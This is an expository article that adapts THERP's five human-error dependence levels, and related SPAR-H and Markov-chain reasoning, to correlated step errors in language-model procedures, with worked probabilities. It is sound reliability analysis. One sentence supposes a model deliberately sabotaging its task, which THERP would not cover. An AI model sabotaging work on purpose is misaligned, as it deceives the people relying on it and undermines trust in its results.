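# THERP dependence levels as a model of correlated step errors in language model procedures

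## Step errors, independence and the origin of THERP's dependence model

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a method for estimating how often people will make mistakes when operating and maintaining complicated equipment. Sandia Laboratories developed it for nuclear weapons work and later adapted it to nuclear power plants. THERP includes a model of dependence, the degree to which failure on one task changes the chance of failure on the next, with five levels from zero to complete.

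Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, also make mistakes as they work through long procedures step by step. The simplest calculations for such procedures treat each mistake as independent of the others. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, those calculations give wrong answers, and THERP's five dependence levels are one possible way to correct them.

### How a language model carries out a procedure

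A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software around it picks one, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the text with that token added. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this process, called autoregressive generation, as conditioning each token on everything the model has generated so far. The model's earlier output is therefore part of its context, the text it works from, alongside the user's instructions. If the model writes a wrong total on the third line of a calculation, that total is part of the input for the fourth.

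Most tokens are too small to mark right or wrong, so the useful unit is the step. A step is any part of the procedure that someone can score, such as a claim, a calculation, a turn in a conversation or a call to an outside tool. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its steps in order.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a very simple procedure. They gave the models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running sum. Each lookup with its addition is one step. Even in a procedure this simple, "correct" needs a definition. Suppose the correct total is 41, but the model writes 14, then correctly adds 5 on the next turn and writes 19. The paper's step accuracy counts the second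 update as correct because it ignores whether the starting value was right. Its task accuracy counts only runs without any mistake, so this run has already failed.

### The independence calculation

Let p be the chance that a step fails, and suppose that p is the same at every step whatever happened before. The first step succeeds with probability 1 - p. The first two both succeed with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and n steps all succeed with probability

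(1 - p)^n.

With a 1% error rate per step, a 10-step procedure succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step procedure about 37% and a 500-step procedure less than 1%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the success rate for 100 steps to about 90%, but a 1,000-step procedure still succeeds only about 37% of the time. The formula applies to series procedures, which succeed only if every step succeeds.

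Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, made this calculation famous as an argument against language models. He presented it in March 2023 at a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A Japanese web note, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the argument in LeCun's own words. If e is the probability that any generated token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of length n is correct with probability (1 - e)^n. LeCun held that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling such models doomed in September 2025.

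Sinha and colleagues drew a more cheerful lesson from the same formula. They asked how long a task can be before the chance of a clean run falls to some chosen level s. Setting (1 - p)^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 - p).

Here p is the error rate of a step, whereas the source formula uses p for its accuracy. For a 50% chance of success, a 1% error rate gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and a 0.5% error rate gives about 138. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish at that success rate, though the improvement would hardly show on a test of single questions.

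The formula can also be used to estimate the error rate per step from the success rate over a whole procedure. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions a model could complete in a single turn while still giving the correct sum at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, managed 2,176. If its steps were independent, that result would imply roughly one error in 10,000 steps. But a model that made errors more often and corrected most of them before answering could reach the same score, so a success rate at one length can't distinguish the two cases.

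### What the calculation assumes

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether the errors of trained systems, working with a verifier that checks their output, are independent and impossible to recover from.

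There are at least three assumptions here, and they fail in different ways. One is that the error rate is constant. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an average rate per token is misleading because a small fraction of "key tokens" largely determines whether a long text stays coherent. That may well be true, but uneven risk alone does not make long tasks easier. If 100 independent steps have an average error rate of 1%, and all the risk sits in two steps that each fail half the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 25%, lower than the 37% for evenly spread risk. The optimistic conclusion holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

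Another assumption is that nothing repairs an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* assumes in its mathematics that further tokens never bring a wrong output closer to the reference answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise treats the inability to roll back an early error as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. Although an emitted token stays in the context, a later sentence can correct it, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such self-correction as routine.

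Sinha and colleagues assumed independence, like the other two assumptions, only for their derivation. In their experiments, models without a separate reasoning phase made more errors when their context contained their own mistakes. When steps are dependent, the probability of success at each step depends on what happened earlier, so it can't simply be taken as 1 - p. Nuclear safety analysts had to find ways of estimating this conditional probability long before language models existed.

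### Human reliability analysis and THERP

Human reliability analysis predicts human error, mostly in settings where errors are dangerous. An analyst breaks a job into tasks, identifies the conditions that make errors more or less likely in each task, and assigns each task a human error probability. Where records exist, that probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives typical values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for skilled actions. The results then go into a larger risk model of a plant, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

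Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, developed THERP with L. W. Rook and introduced the name in November 1962 at a Human Factors Society meeting in New York. The symposium papers appeared as Swain, Altman and Rook (1963), *Human Error Quantification*. Through the 1960s the method was used mainly in nuclear weapons assembly, and it reached the power industry through WASH-1400, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety. Swain and a Sandia colleague, Henry Guttmann, then spent several years turning the method into a handbook. The draft, Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, came out the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and the final version followed in 1983. Nearly three decades later, Boring still called THERP the best known and most widely used of the field's methods, which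 numbered 39 by one count.

In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann define a human error as an action outside the limits that the system tolerates, with no suggestion of blame. This definition doesn't require a human mind, so it applies fairly easily to a language model's steps. They exclude malevolent behavior and consider only people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail, so the method would not cover a model that sabotaged its task on purpose.

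Swain and Guttmann also had little data. They described their field as barely past its infancy, and they took most of their probabilities from loosely related tasks or from their own judgment. Decades later, Swain told Boring that the tables should have changed far more than they did, and that the research to change them had never come. The handbook is therefore better thought of as a set of informed working hypotheses than as a body of measurements, and Swain and Guttmann asked others to test it.

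### Conditional probabilities and the two valves

The basic tool of THERP is a probability tree. Swain and Guttmann illustrate it with a technician who first sets up test equipment (task A) and then calibrates a sensor with it (task B). The tree starts with two branches, for success and failure on A. Each branch then splits into success and failure on B, which makes four paths. The analyst writes a probability on each branch and multiplies along a path to get its probability. The four path probabilities must add up to 1, so the analyst can check the work by summing them.

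The branches for task B carry conditional probabilities, which are the chances of each outcome on B given the outcome on A. The probability of failure on B is P(F|S) after success on A and P(F|F) after failure on A. If the two are equal, the tasks are independent. THERP distinguishes both from the basic human error probability, which is the chance of failing at a task considered on its own. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the joint probability, which is the chance that the whole combination of outcomes occurs.

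Swain and Guttmann illustrate dependence with two valves that an operator has to reopen after maintenance. The valves are redundant because the safety system works if either one is open, so harm follows only if the operator forgets both. The basic probability of forgetting a valve of this type is 0.01. An analyst who assumes independence multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gets 0.0001. But the valves are next to each other, and Swain and Guttmann suppose that an operator who forgets the first is certain to forget the second. P(F|F) is then 1, and the joint probability is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is 100 times the estimate that assumed independence.

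Suppose instead that the system needs both valves open, which makes the job a series procedure, and that an operator who remembers the first valve always remembers the second.

| | Operator forgets both valves | Operator forgets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Complete dependence | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dependence makes the redundant arrangement much less reliable, but it roughly halves the failure rate of the series one because the same number of forgotten valves falls on fewer occasions. The way a procedure's steps combine therefore determines whether dependence helps or harms it, which people can easily miss when they talk about errors that "compound".

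### Positive dependence, negative dependence and the five levels

The valve example shows positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Swain and Guttmann also describe a milder case, in which a technician miscalibrates each of two gauges 5% of the time when it is taken alone, but miscalibrates the second 20% of the time after failing on the first. Under negative dependence, failure makes later failure less likely and success makes it more likely. Someone who has just made a mistake may take extra care over the next task, and someone who has just succeeded may grow overconfident. Swain and Guttmann left negative dependence out of their model because they judged it rare in power plants, where people usually cooperate. It is less clear that it can be left out for language models. A false statement in the context could lead the model to produce others that fit with it,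 but an error message from a tool could equally prompt the model to check its work.

Errors can also be correlated without one causing another. Swain and Guttmann distinguish direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task changes the conditions for the next, from common causes such as stress, which raise the error rate on every task at once. They found little practical use for this distinction, since an analyst can include both effects in a single estimate. For a language model, an ambiguous instruction or an unfamiliar subject might be the counterpart of stress. Errors would cluster in those runs even if no error influenced the next, and removing a wrong line from the context would then not prevent later errors.

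WASH-1400, which called dependence "coupling", made the first attempt to assign numbers between the extremes. For moderate dependence, the analysts took the geometric mean of the joint probabilities under independence and complete dependence. For the two valves, that is the square root of 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.001. For high dependence, they took the geometric mean of the moderate and complete results, which is about 0.003. In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann replaced this scheme with one they considered easier to understand and somewhat more cautious. They also added a low level, so the five levels were zero, low, moderate, high and complete. They advised analysts to use the levels only where no data on the actual conditional probabilities existed.

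Recorded trajectories can supply such data for language models in quantities that plant analysts never had. Do a model's step errors depend on one another? If so, can THERP's five levels, which two human-factors specialists devised for people working on valves and gauges, describe that dependence?

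## The five levels and their formulas

In THERP's dependence model, the analyst calculates each step's conditional error probability from its basic error probability, p, and its level of dependence on the step before. Swain and Guttmann give two equations for each level, one for failure after a failure and one for success after a success. In the table below, q stands for 1 - p, the basic probability of success.

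| Level | Chance of failure after a failure | Chance of success after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | q |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | (1 + 19q)/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | (1 + 6q)/7 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | (1 + q)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The other two probabilities follow by subtraction. For example, a step that fails 15% of the time after a failure succeeds the other 85% of the time.

### One formula behind the five levels

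The low-dependence equation, (1 + 19p)/20, is the same as 1/20 + (19/20)p. It starts at p and moves one-twentieth of the way toward 1. The moderate equation moves one-seventh of the way and the high equation moves half of it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five failure equations as a single formula with one adjustable number. They express that number as a percentage. Written as a fraction a between 0 and 1, it gives

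P(F|F) = a + (1 - a)p.

The fraction a is the dependence weight, and the five levels set it to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The success equations have the same form, with q in place of p. Subtracting them from 1 gives the chance of failing after a success:

P(F|S) = (1 - a)p.

The weight a is like the probability that a biased coin lands heads before each step. On heads, the step repeats the outcome of the previous step. On tails, it is a fresh attempt that fails with probability p. After a failure, the step fails for certain on heads and with probability p on tails, so its overall probability of failing is a + (1 - a)p. After a success, it can fail only on tails, so that probability is (1 - a)p. The two probabilities always differ by a. Under low dependence, for example, a step is five percentage points more likely to fail after a failure than after a success, whatever its basic error probability.

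The model also assumes that success carries over from one step to the next as strongly as failure does, because it applies the same weight to both.

Swain and Guttmann apply the equations to three tasks with basic error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. They assume low dependence between the first two tasks, high dependence between the last two, and that each task depends only on the one immediately before it. If the first task fails, the second fails with probability (1 + 19 × 0.003)/20, or 0.05285. If the second fails, the third fails with probability (1 + 0.005)/2, or 0.5025. The chance that all three fail is 0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025, about 27 in a million. If the tasks were independent, the chance would be 15 in a billion, roughly 1,800 times smaller.

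The chance that all three tasks succeed changes much less, from 99.10% under independence to 99.37% with these levels. Dependence therefore reduces the chance of at least one error by a little under a third.

### What happens when errors are rare

The conditional error probabilities after a failure look like this for three values of p:

| Level | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
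| Zero | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The low, moderate and high values hardly change between the last two columns, even though p falls tenfold, because P(F|F) can never be smaller than the weight a. Swain and Guttmann therefore suggest that analysts skip the equations when p is 0.01 or lower and use 0.05 for low dependence, 0.15 for moderate and 0.5 for high.

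The ratio of P(F|F) to p equals a/p + (1 - a), so for a fixed weight a it grows as errors become rarer. For low dependence, the ratio is 1.45 when p is 0.1, about 6 when p is 0.01 and about 51 when p is 0.001. "Low" is therefore a misleading name when the performer is reliable. Suppose a language model fails one step in 1,000 normally and one step in 100 right after an error. Most people would call that tenfold increase serious, but the weight that produces it is only 0.009, less than a fifth of THERP's weight for low dependence. An analyst who rounded to the nearest level would choose zero dependence and ignore the increase, while one who chose low dependence would overstate the error rate after a failure about fivefold.

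Swain and Guttmann saw the growing ratio as an advantage because they had little confidence in very low error probabilities, and multiplying two of them gives an even lower one. If two independent tasks each have a basic error probability of 0.003, both fail nine times in a million, a rate they called "unbelievably low" for most human actions. Low dependence raises the rate to about 160 in a million.

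Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) raise a related concern about tiny probabilities in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, noting that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. If an analyst puts the chance of a human error at one in a million, causes left out of the analysis could easily matter more than the error itself.

This is a good reason for caution in a safety estimate that rests on judgement, but it isn't evidence that one error raises the chance of the next to at least 5%. With thousands of recorded steps from a language model, an analyst can measure small probabilities directly and needs a built-in margin much less.

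R. G. Easterling of Sandia's statistics division proposed an alternative in an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's chapter on dependence. In Easterling's approach, a failure on the first task multiplies the odds of failure on the second (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) by a factor L. If p is 0.01 and L is 100, the odds rise from 1/99 to 100/99 and the conditional error probability is about 0.5, almost the same as under high dependence. If p is 0.001, the same L gives only 0.09, whereas high dependence still gives 0.5. The two approaches therefore give different predictions for more reliable performers, and anyone with records from models of differing reliability could test them against each other.

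The formulas also give odd results when neighboring steps differ in difficulty, because the probability that both fail depends on which comes first. Swain and Guttmann give the example of two tasks with high dependence between them and basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Both fail with probability 0.005 if the more error-prone task comes first, but 0.0005 if it comes second.

The order also affects the later task's overall error rate. Averaged over success and failure on the earlier task, this rate is a × (earlier task's p) + (1 - a) × (later task's p), which is 0.0055 in either order in this example. A task with a basic error probability of 0.001 would fail more than five times as often as normal because it followed a harder one, and a task with a basic error probability of 0.01 would fail about half as often as normal because it followed an easier one. Swain and Guttmann thought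 this would seldom matter in power plants, where the basic probabilities in a problem are usually equal or within a factor of three. That assumption needs checking for a language model's procedure, which may well mix trivial copying with difficult reasoning.

### How an analyst picks a level

Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing a level but no fixed rules. Dependence increases as two actions come closer together in time and space. When different people perform the actions, it increases as their status, training and responsibilities become more similar. Stress is a shared cause of errors and may also strengthen the effect of one error on the next. The analyst has to judge each pair of neighboring tasks separately, because the level can change along a series.

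Functional relatedness is often the central consideration in choosing a dependence level. Two items are closely related if the operator treats them as a single unit. In some control rooms, for example, operators turn a pair of valve switches together, one with each hand. An operator who forgets one will almost certainly forget the other, so dependence is complete for forgetting. For turning the switches the wrong way, complete dependence is still reasonable if both turn clockwise, but probably not if one is the mirror image of the other. The same two actions can therefore need different levels for different kinds of error.

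An analyst who can't decide between two levels should take the higher one. Swain and Guttmann explain that this raises both the estimated probability that all the tasks fail and the estimated probability that they all succeed. The rule is therefore cautious for redundant steps but optimistic for a series procedure, so someone estimating whether a language model will finish a long task without an error should lean toward the lower level.

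They use a tax return to show how the levels differ:

- A customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm can't detect the error, so dependence is complete.
- A man adds up a column of figures and immediately checks it by adding in the same direction. Dependence between the sum and the check is high.
- He checks the column by adding in the opposite direction. Dependence is low, though not zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and may misread it both times.
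- He waits a day and repeats the work without looking at the first attempt. Dependence is zero for the arithmetic. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he is likely to misread it the same way again, so for that error dependence is high or complete.

In the last case, a delay and a fresh start remove some kinds of dependence but not others. This distinction probably matters for language models too. Rerunning a calculation may catch an arithmetic slip, but it won't necessarily catch a misreading that the task's wording encourages.

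Swain and Guttmann say that complete independence is unusual in human work, but they usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure if the operator has started the task and is using the instructions. This is perhaps their closest case to a language model working through a list of steps in its prompt. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's mistakes become part of the text it works from, while the operator's instructions stay the same.

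### The calibration example

Sometimes none of the levels fits. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three setpoints, the values at which plant equipment is meant to respond. The technician first sets up the test equipment, with a 0.01 probability of setting it up wrong. A wrong setup will miscalibrate all three setpoints unless the technician notices.

The first setpoint appears to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it. This happens every time, so the conditional probability of the error is 1. When the second setpoint also appears to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time, rechecks the setup and finds the mistake. The probability of carrying on is 0.1. A technician who has accepted two adjustments will accept the third as well, so the last probability is 1. The chance of miscalibrating all three is

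0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001.

Swain and Guttmann estimated the 0.1 directly because they didn't think the dependence model covered this case adequately. They write that an analyst should always use the estimate that inspires the most confidence.

They then refine the example by supposing that half of the faulty setups cause a small miscalibration and half a large one. Small miscalibrations follow the same pattern as before. A large one makes the technician suspicious 90% of the time at the first setpoint and, if not then, 99% of the time at the second. The chance of missing all three is then 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 0.0005, almost all of it from small miscalibrations.

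In this example, the effects of a large error give the technician stronger evidence that something is wrong than the effects of a small one. The formula has only one weight for each pair of steps, so it doesn't account for the size of the error. An analyst could give large and small errors different weights, but would first have to know how often each occurs.

### SPAR-H's decision table

Two analysts following such loose guidelines could easily choose different levels. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, keeps THERP's five levels but reduces the choice between them to four questions with two possible answers each. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains the psychology behind these questions.

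| Question | Answer that points to more dependence | Why the other answer points to less |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The same person or crew | New people may not share the mistaken view |
| When? | Close in time | People forget over a longer gap |
| Where? | The same location | A new place can supply new information |
| Are there additional cues? | No | A new cue can make people think again |

The analyst answers the questions and looks up the level for that combination. The analyst assigns complete dependence when the same crew acts again soon afterward, in the same place and with no new cues. When people check one another's work, a further rule sets the minimum level at moderate for the third error in the sequence and high for the fourth.

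Whaley and colleagues warn against using the table mechanically. THERP deals with small actions such as pressing a button or turning a switch, while SPAR-H deals with whole failure events, each of which usually consists of several tasks. Whaley and colleagues regard independence as the normal case at that scale. They attribute dependence between failures to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one to the next. They tell analysts to choose a different level from the one in the table if they can justify it. They also caution against counting a factor such as stress or time pressure twice, once in the basic error probability and again as dependence, a point Whaley and Kelly develop further.

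Whaley and Kelly argue that the cause of the first error also affects the chance of another. If an operator presses the wrong button but understands the situation, another error is no more likely than before. If the operator has misdiagnosed the situation, further errors are more likely until something corrects the diagnosis. An alarm, a colleague's question or even a restroom break can correct it, but new information has no effect if the operator explains it away.

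Whaley and Kelly apply this to a reactor that was losing coolant during a shutdown. If the operators disbelieve their instruments and fail to diagnose the leak, they then have 70 minutes to start injecting coolant before the core is damaged. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between missing the leak and failing to inject coolant to zero, because they judge that as the coolant level drops, pump malfunctions and the resulting alarms would force the operators to recognize the leak.

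The SPAR-H table gives poor results when applied literally to a language model. Consecutive steps in a trajectory come from the same model, moments apart and in the same context, so unless a tool or a user supplies something new, all four of the table's factors indicate complete dependence. That would mean a model gets every step wrong after its first error, which is far too strong. Whaley and Kelly's underlying questions are more useful: was the error a slip or a misunderstanding, and has the model since received information that could lead it to correct the error? The NRC has since taken a similar approach in a newer dependency model, which is based on how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

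### Where 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 came from

The resulting probability depends on the number assigned to the chosen level, however carefully an analyst chooses it. Swain and Guttmann set these numbers largely by checking whether they gave believable results for the range of error probabilities usual in nuclear plants. They rejected two other scales because the results looked wrong.

One of these was logarithmic. If p is 10 to the power x, low, moderate and high dependence give 10 to the powers 3x/4, x/2 and x/4. For two tasks with the same p, the moderate and high values match those from WASH-1400's geometric means, which appeared in the NRC's *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

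The other scale divided the distance from p to 1 into quarters. Here are all three scales for p = 0.003, a value that Swain and Guttmann used for many ordinary errors:

| Level | Logarithmic scale | Quarter steps | Adopted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Moderate | 0.055 | 0.50 | 0.145 |
| High | 0.234 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Swain and Guttmann thought that the logarithmic scale made joint failures too unlikely. Under low dependence, two of these tasks would both fail only about 39 times in a million, and they feared this would lead people to underestimate human error. They objected to quarter steps because the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. For two tasks with p = 0.01, it would multiply the chance that both fail by about 25.

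The THERP handbook sets the conditional error probability for low, moderate and high dependence at 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from p, the step's error probability without dependence, to 1. The moderate equation uses 1/7 (14.3%) instead of 15%, presumably because it is a simpler fraction. The handbook has no level between high and complete dependence because adding one would change the joint probability very little. Even moving all the way from high to complete dependence can at most double it.

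Swain and Guttmann described the constants as "interim values" for that edition of the handbook and said work on dependence was continuing. They also doubted that anyone would ever fully succeed in building a model that was both statistically sound and realistic about people. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the equations without modification for over four decades, although the handbook recommended revising the values as data became available. They conclude that the values had no documented technical basis, and their own early estimates from simulator experiments vary widely from one pair of actions to another.

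Their verdict is fair if "technical basis" means measurements. Swain and Guttmann did give reasons, but these concern which joint probabilities seem plausible for people in a nuclear plant, mostly at basic error probabilities of 0.01 or less, and they don't carry over to language models. An analyst who applies the formula to a model should therefore estimate a from the model's own trajectories and check whether a stays the same when p changes, as THERP assumes.

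## What the formulas imply over a long procedure

THERP's equations cover one pair of steps at a time, but an analyst can apply them repeatedly to describe a whole trajectory. The first step fails with probability p. For each later step, a flip of the biased coin from the previous section determines whether the step repeats the previous step's outcome or is a fresh attempt. If p is the same throughout, this is a two-state Markov chain, in which each step's chance of failure depends only on whether the previous step failed.

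Swain and Guttmann admitted that ignoring everything before the preceding task was "not entirely valid". But they thought the preceding task usually had the main influence, and that a more detailed model should wait for better data.

The overall error rate of the chain stays at p, because a copy of a step that fails with probability p also fails with probability p. A 100-step procedure with p = 0.01 therefore contains one error on average, whatever the value of a.

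The weight a is also the correlation between the outcomes of neighboring steps. Two neighboring steps both fail with probability p(a + (1 - a)p). Subtracting p², the probability under independence, gives the covariance, a·p(1 - p). Dividing that by the variance of a single outcome, p(1 - p), gives a. The correlation falls to a² for steps two apart and a³ for steps three apart. Under moderate dependence, the correlation is 0.14 for neighboring steps and 0.02 for steps two apart.

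Runs of consecutive errors are short as well. Their average length is 1/((1 - a)(1 - p)). For p = 0.01, that is about 1.2 errors under moderate dependence and 2 under high dependence. Representing a language model that goes wrong once and stays wrong for the next 50 steps would require a value of a much closer to 1 than those of THERP's intermediate levels.

### Basic probabilities and overall error rates

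When neighboring steps differ in difficulty, dependence moves the later step's overall error rate toward the earlier step's. Under complete dependence the two rates are equal, however difficult the later step is on its own.

This explains why Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, found a conflict between THERP and probability theory. In their example, event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04. The probability of B given A is highest when B happens only if A does, a case they call maximum positive dependence, and it is then 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057. THERP's complete dependence sets this probability to 1. They also prove that THERP's equations satisfy Bayes' law only when the two events are equally likely.

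Herberger and Boring use 0.04 as the overall probability of B, whereas THERP uses it as the probability of B when nothing earlier influences it. Under complete dependence in THERP, B's overall probability rises to 0.7, which is consistent with the laws of probability. Herberger and Boring's proof applies THERP's equation in both directions, from A to B and from B to A, but in THERP the influence runs only from the earlier task to the later one.

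Their objection does matter to anyone who takes p from records, because records give overall failure rates. Suppose one step fails in 10% of recorded runs and the next step in 1%. An analyst who treats these as basic probabilities and chooses high dependence will conclude that both steps fail in 0.1 × 0.505, or about 5%, of runs. But both steps can't fail in 5% of runs if the later step fails in only 1%.

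Herberger and Boring propose dependence levels that never exceed the ceiling. High dependence lies halfway between independence and the ceiling, and each lower level halves the remaining distance to independence. For equally likely events, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, compared with THERP's 1/2, 1/7 and 1/20. They also define matching levels of negative dependence.

### Series and redundant steps

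In a series procedure, a clean run needs the first step to succeed, with probability 1 - p. Each later step then follows a success, so it fails with probability (1 - a)p. The chance that all n steps succeed is therefore

(1 - p) × (1 - (1 - a)p)^(n - 1).

Two redundant steps both fail with probability p(a + (1 - a)p). With p = 0.01, the levels give these results:

| Level | Chance that 100 series steps all succeed | Average errors in a run that has any | Chance that two redundant steps both fail |
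|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 0.38 | 1.6 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.0015 |
| High | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

As with the two valves, series success improves because the errors fall on fewer runs. Under complete dependence, 99 runs in 100 are perfect and the other is wrong at every step. The same clustering makes redundant steps less effective.

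Weak dependence affects the redundant arrangement much more than the series one. Moving from zero to low dependence barely changes the series result, as Swain and Guttmann noted, but it makes the joint failure of the redundant steps six times as likely. A weight of 1/20 therefore matters to someone who relies on a second step to catch an error in the first, even though it is negligible for estimating whether a long series procedure will finish cleanly.

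Many procedures combine both arrangements. Swain and Guttmann work through an example in which an operator restores three valves one after another, with high dependence between the tasks. The system works if the third valve and at least one of the other two work. Each valve also has a 0.001 chance of a mechanical fault. If the operator's basic error probability is 0.01 for every valve, dependence raises the failure probability of the system slightly, from 1.1% to 1.4%. If the basic error probability is 0.05 for the third valve only, dependence lowers the failure probability from 5.1% to 3.8% using their rounded figures, or to 3.3% using the exact equations.

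Most of that improvement comes from averaging unequal probabilities. The third valve follows an easier task, so its overall error rate falls from 5% to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 3%. There is no obvious reason why copying a number correctly should make a language model less likely to err on a difficult deduction that follows. An analyst who finds that dependence helps a mixed procedure should check whether the gain comes from this averaging.

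### When only failure carries over

The gains in the series column depend on THERP's assumption that a success makes the next success more likely. In a pure snowballing model, the chance of failure instead stays at p after a success and rises to a + (1 - a)p only after a failure.

Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, built a model of this kind at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They assumed that a technician who performs one action correctly is no longer influenced by earlier failures. They also assumed that the influence grows while failures continue. After m failures in a row, the next action fails with probability

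1 - (1 - p)(1 - k)^m,

where k is their dependence factor. With p = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the chance of another failure is 31% after one failure, 51% after two and 66% after three. Two redundant actions then both fail about 31 times in 10,000, three all fail about 16 times and four about 10 times. Under independence, going from two to four would have cut the failure probability by a factor of 10,000, but here the factor is only three.

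Samanta and Mitra concluded that two redundant actions with p = 0.001 are a better choice than three with p = 0.01 once k exceeds about 0.03, although both sets have a joint failure probability of one in a million under independence. From 111 reported errors in power plants, they estimated k at about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for groups of two, three and four components. These estimates are rough because the reports omitted the number of successful actions, which Samanta and Mitra had to reconstruct by assuming a 1% error rate.

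In a series procedure, snowballing does not change the chance of a clean run, because every step in a clean run follows a success. At p = 0.01, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99^100, or 0.366, for any value of a. Snowballing does increase the number of errors in the runs that fail.

These extra errors do change the pooled error rate, the share of all steps that are wrong, including those after the first error. In the long run, the chain must enter the failed state as often as it leaves it. If r is the pooled error rate, then (1 - r)p = r(1 - a)(1 - p), which gives

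r = p / (p + (1 - a)(1 - p)).

With p = 0.01 and a = 0.5, r is 0.0198, almost twice p. An analyst who uses r as the error rate in the independence formula will calculate 0.9802^100 and predict a clean run 13.5% of the time, when the true figure is 36.6%.

The same mistake can rank two language models in the wrong order. Suppose one model makes independent errors at a rate of 1.5% per step, while another snowballs with p = 0.01 and a = 0.5. The independent model has the lower pooled error rate, 1.5% against 1.98%, but it completes 100 steps without an error only 22% of the time, compared with 37% for the snowballing model. Someone who can use partly correct work may still prefer the model with fewer errors overall.

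Pooled rates are also misleading when success on one step makes success on the next more likely. Under THERP's high dependence, the pooled rate is 0.01, and the independence formula gives a 0.37 chance of a clean run when the true chance is 0.60. A series calculation should instead use the first-error hazard, the chance that a step fails given that every earlier step succeeded. This hazard is 0.01 in the snowballing example and, after the first step, 0.005 under THERP's high dependence.

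Sinha and colleagues' step accuracy for their running-sum task is a pooled figure, so multiplying it across turns would repeat the pooled-rate error. Their task accuracy can be used without multiplying, and it fell below 50% within 15 turns for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without a reasoning phase in this experiment.

### Why calibrated steps need not give a calibrated total

Instead of relying on averages, an agent might state its confidence at each step. These confidences are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the steps given a confidence of 90% succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying the confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole procedure succeeds, even when every step is perfectly calibrated.

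Their proof uses a two-step procedure and one toss of a fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the procedure succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Confidences of 0.5 are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, yet the procedure never succeeds.

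For any two steps with success probabilities s1 and s2 and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

s1·s2 + ρ√(s1(1 - s1))√(s2(1 - s2)).

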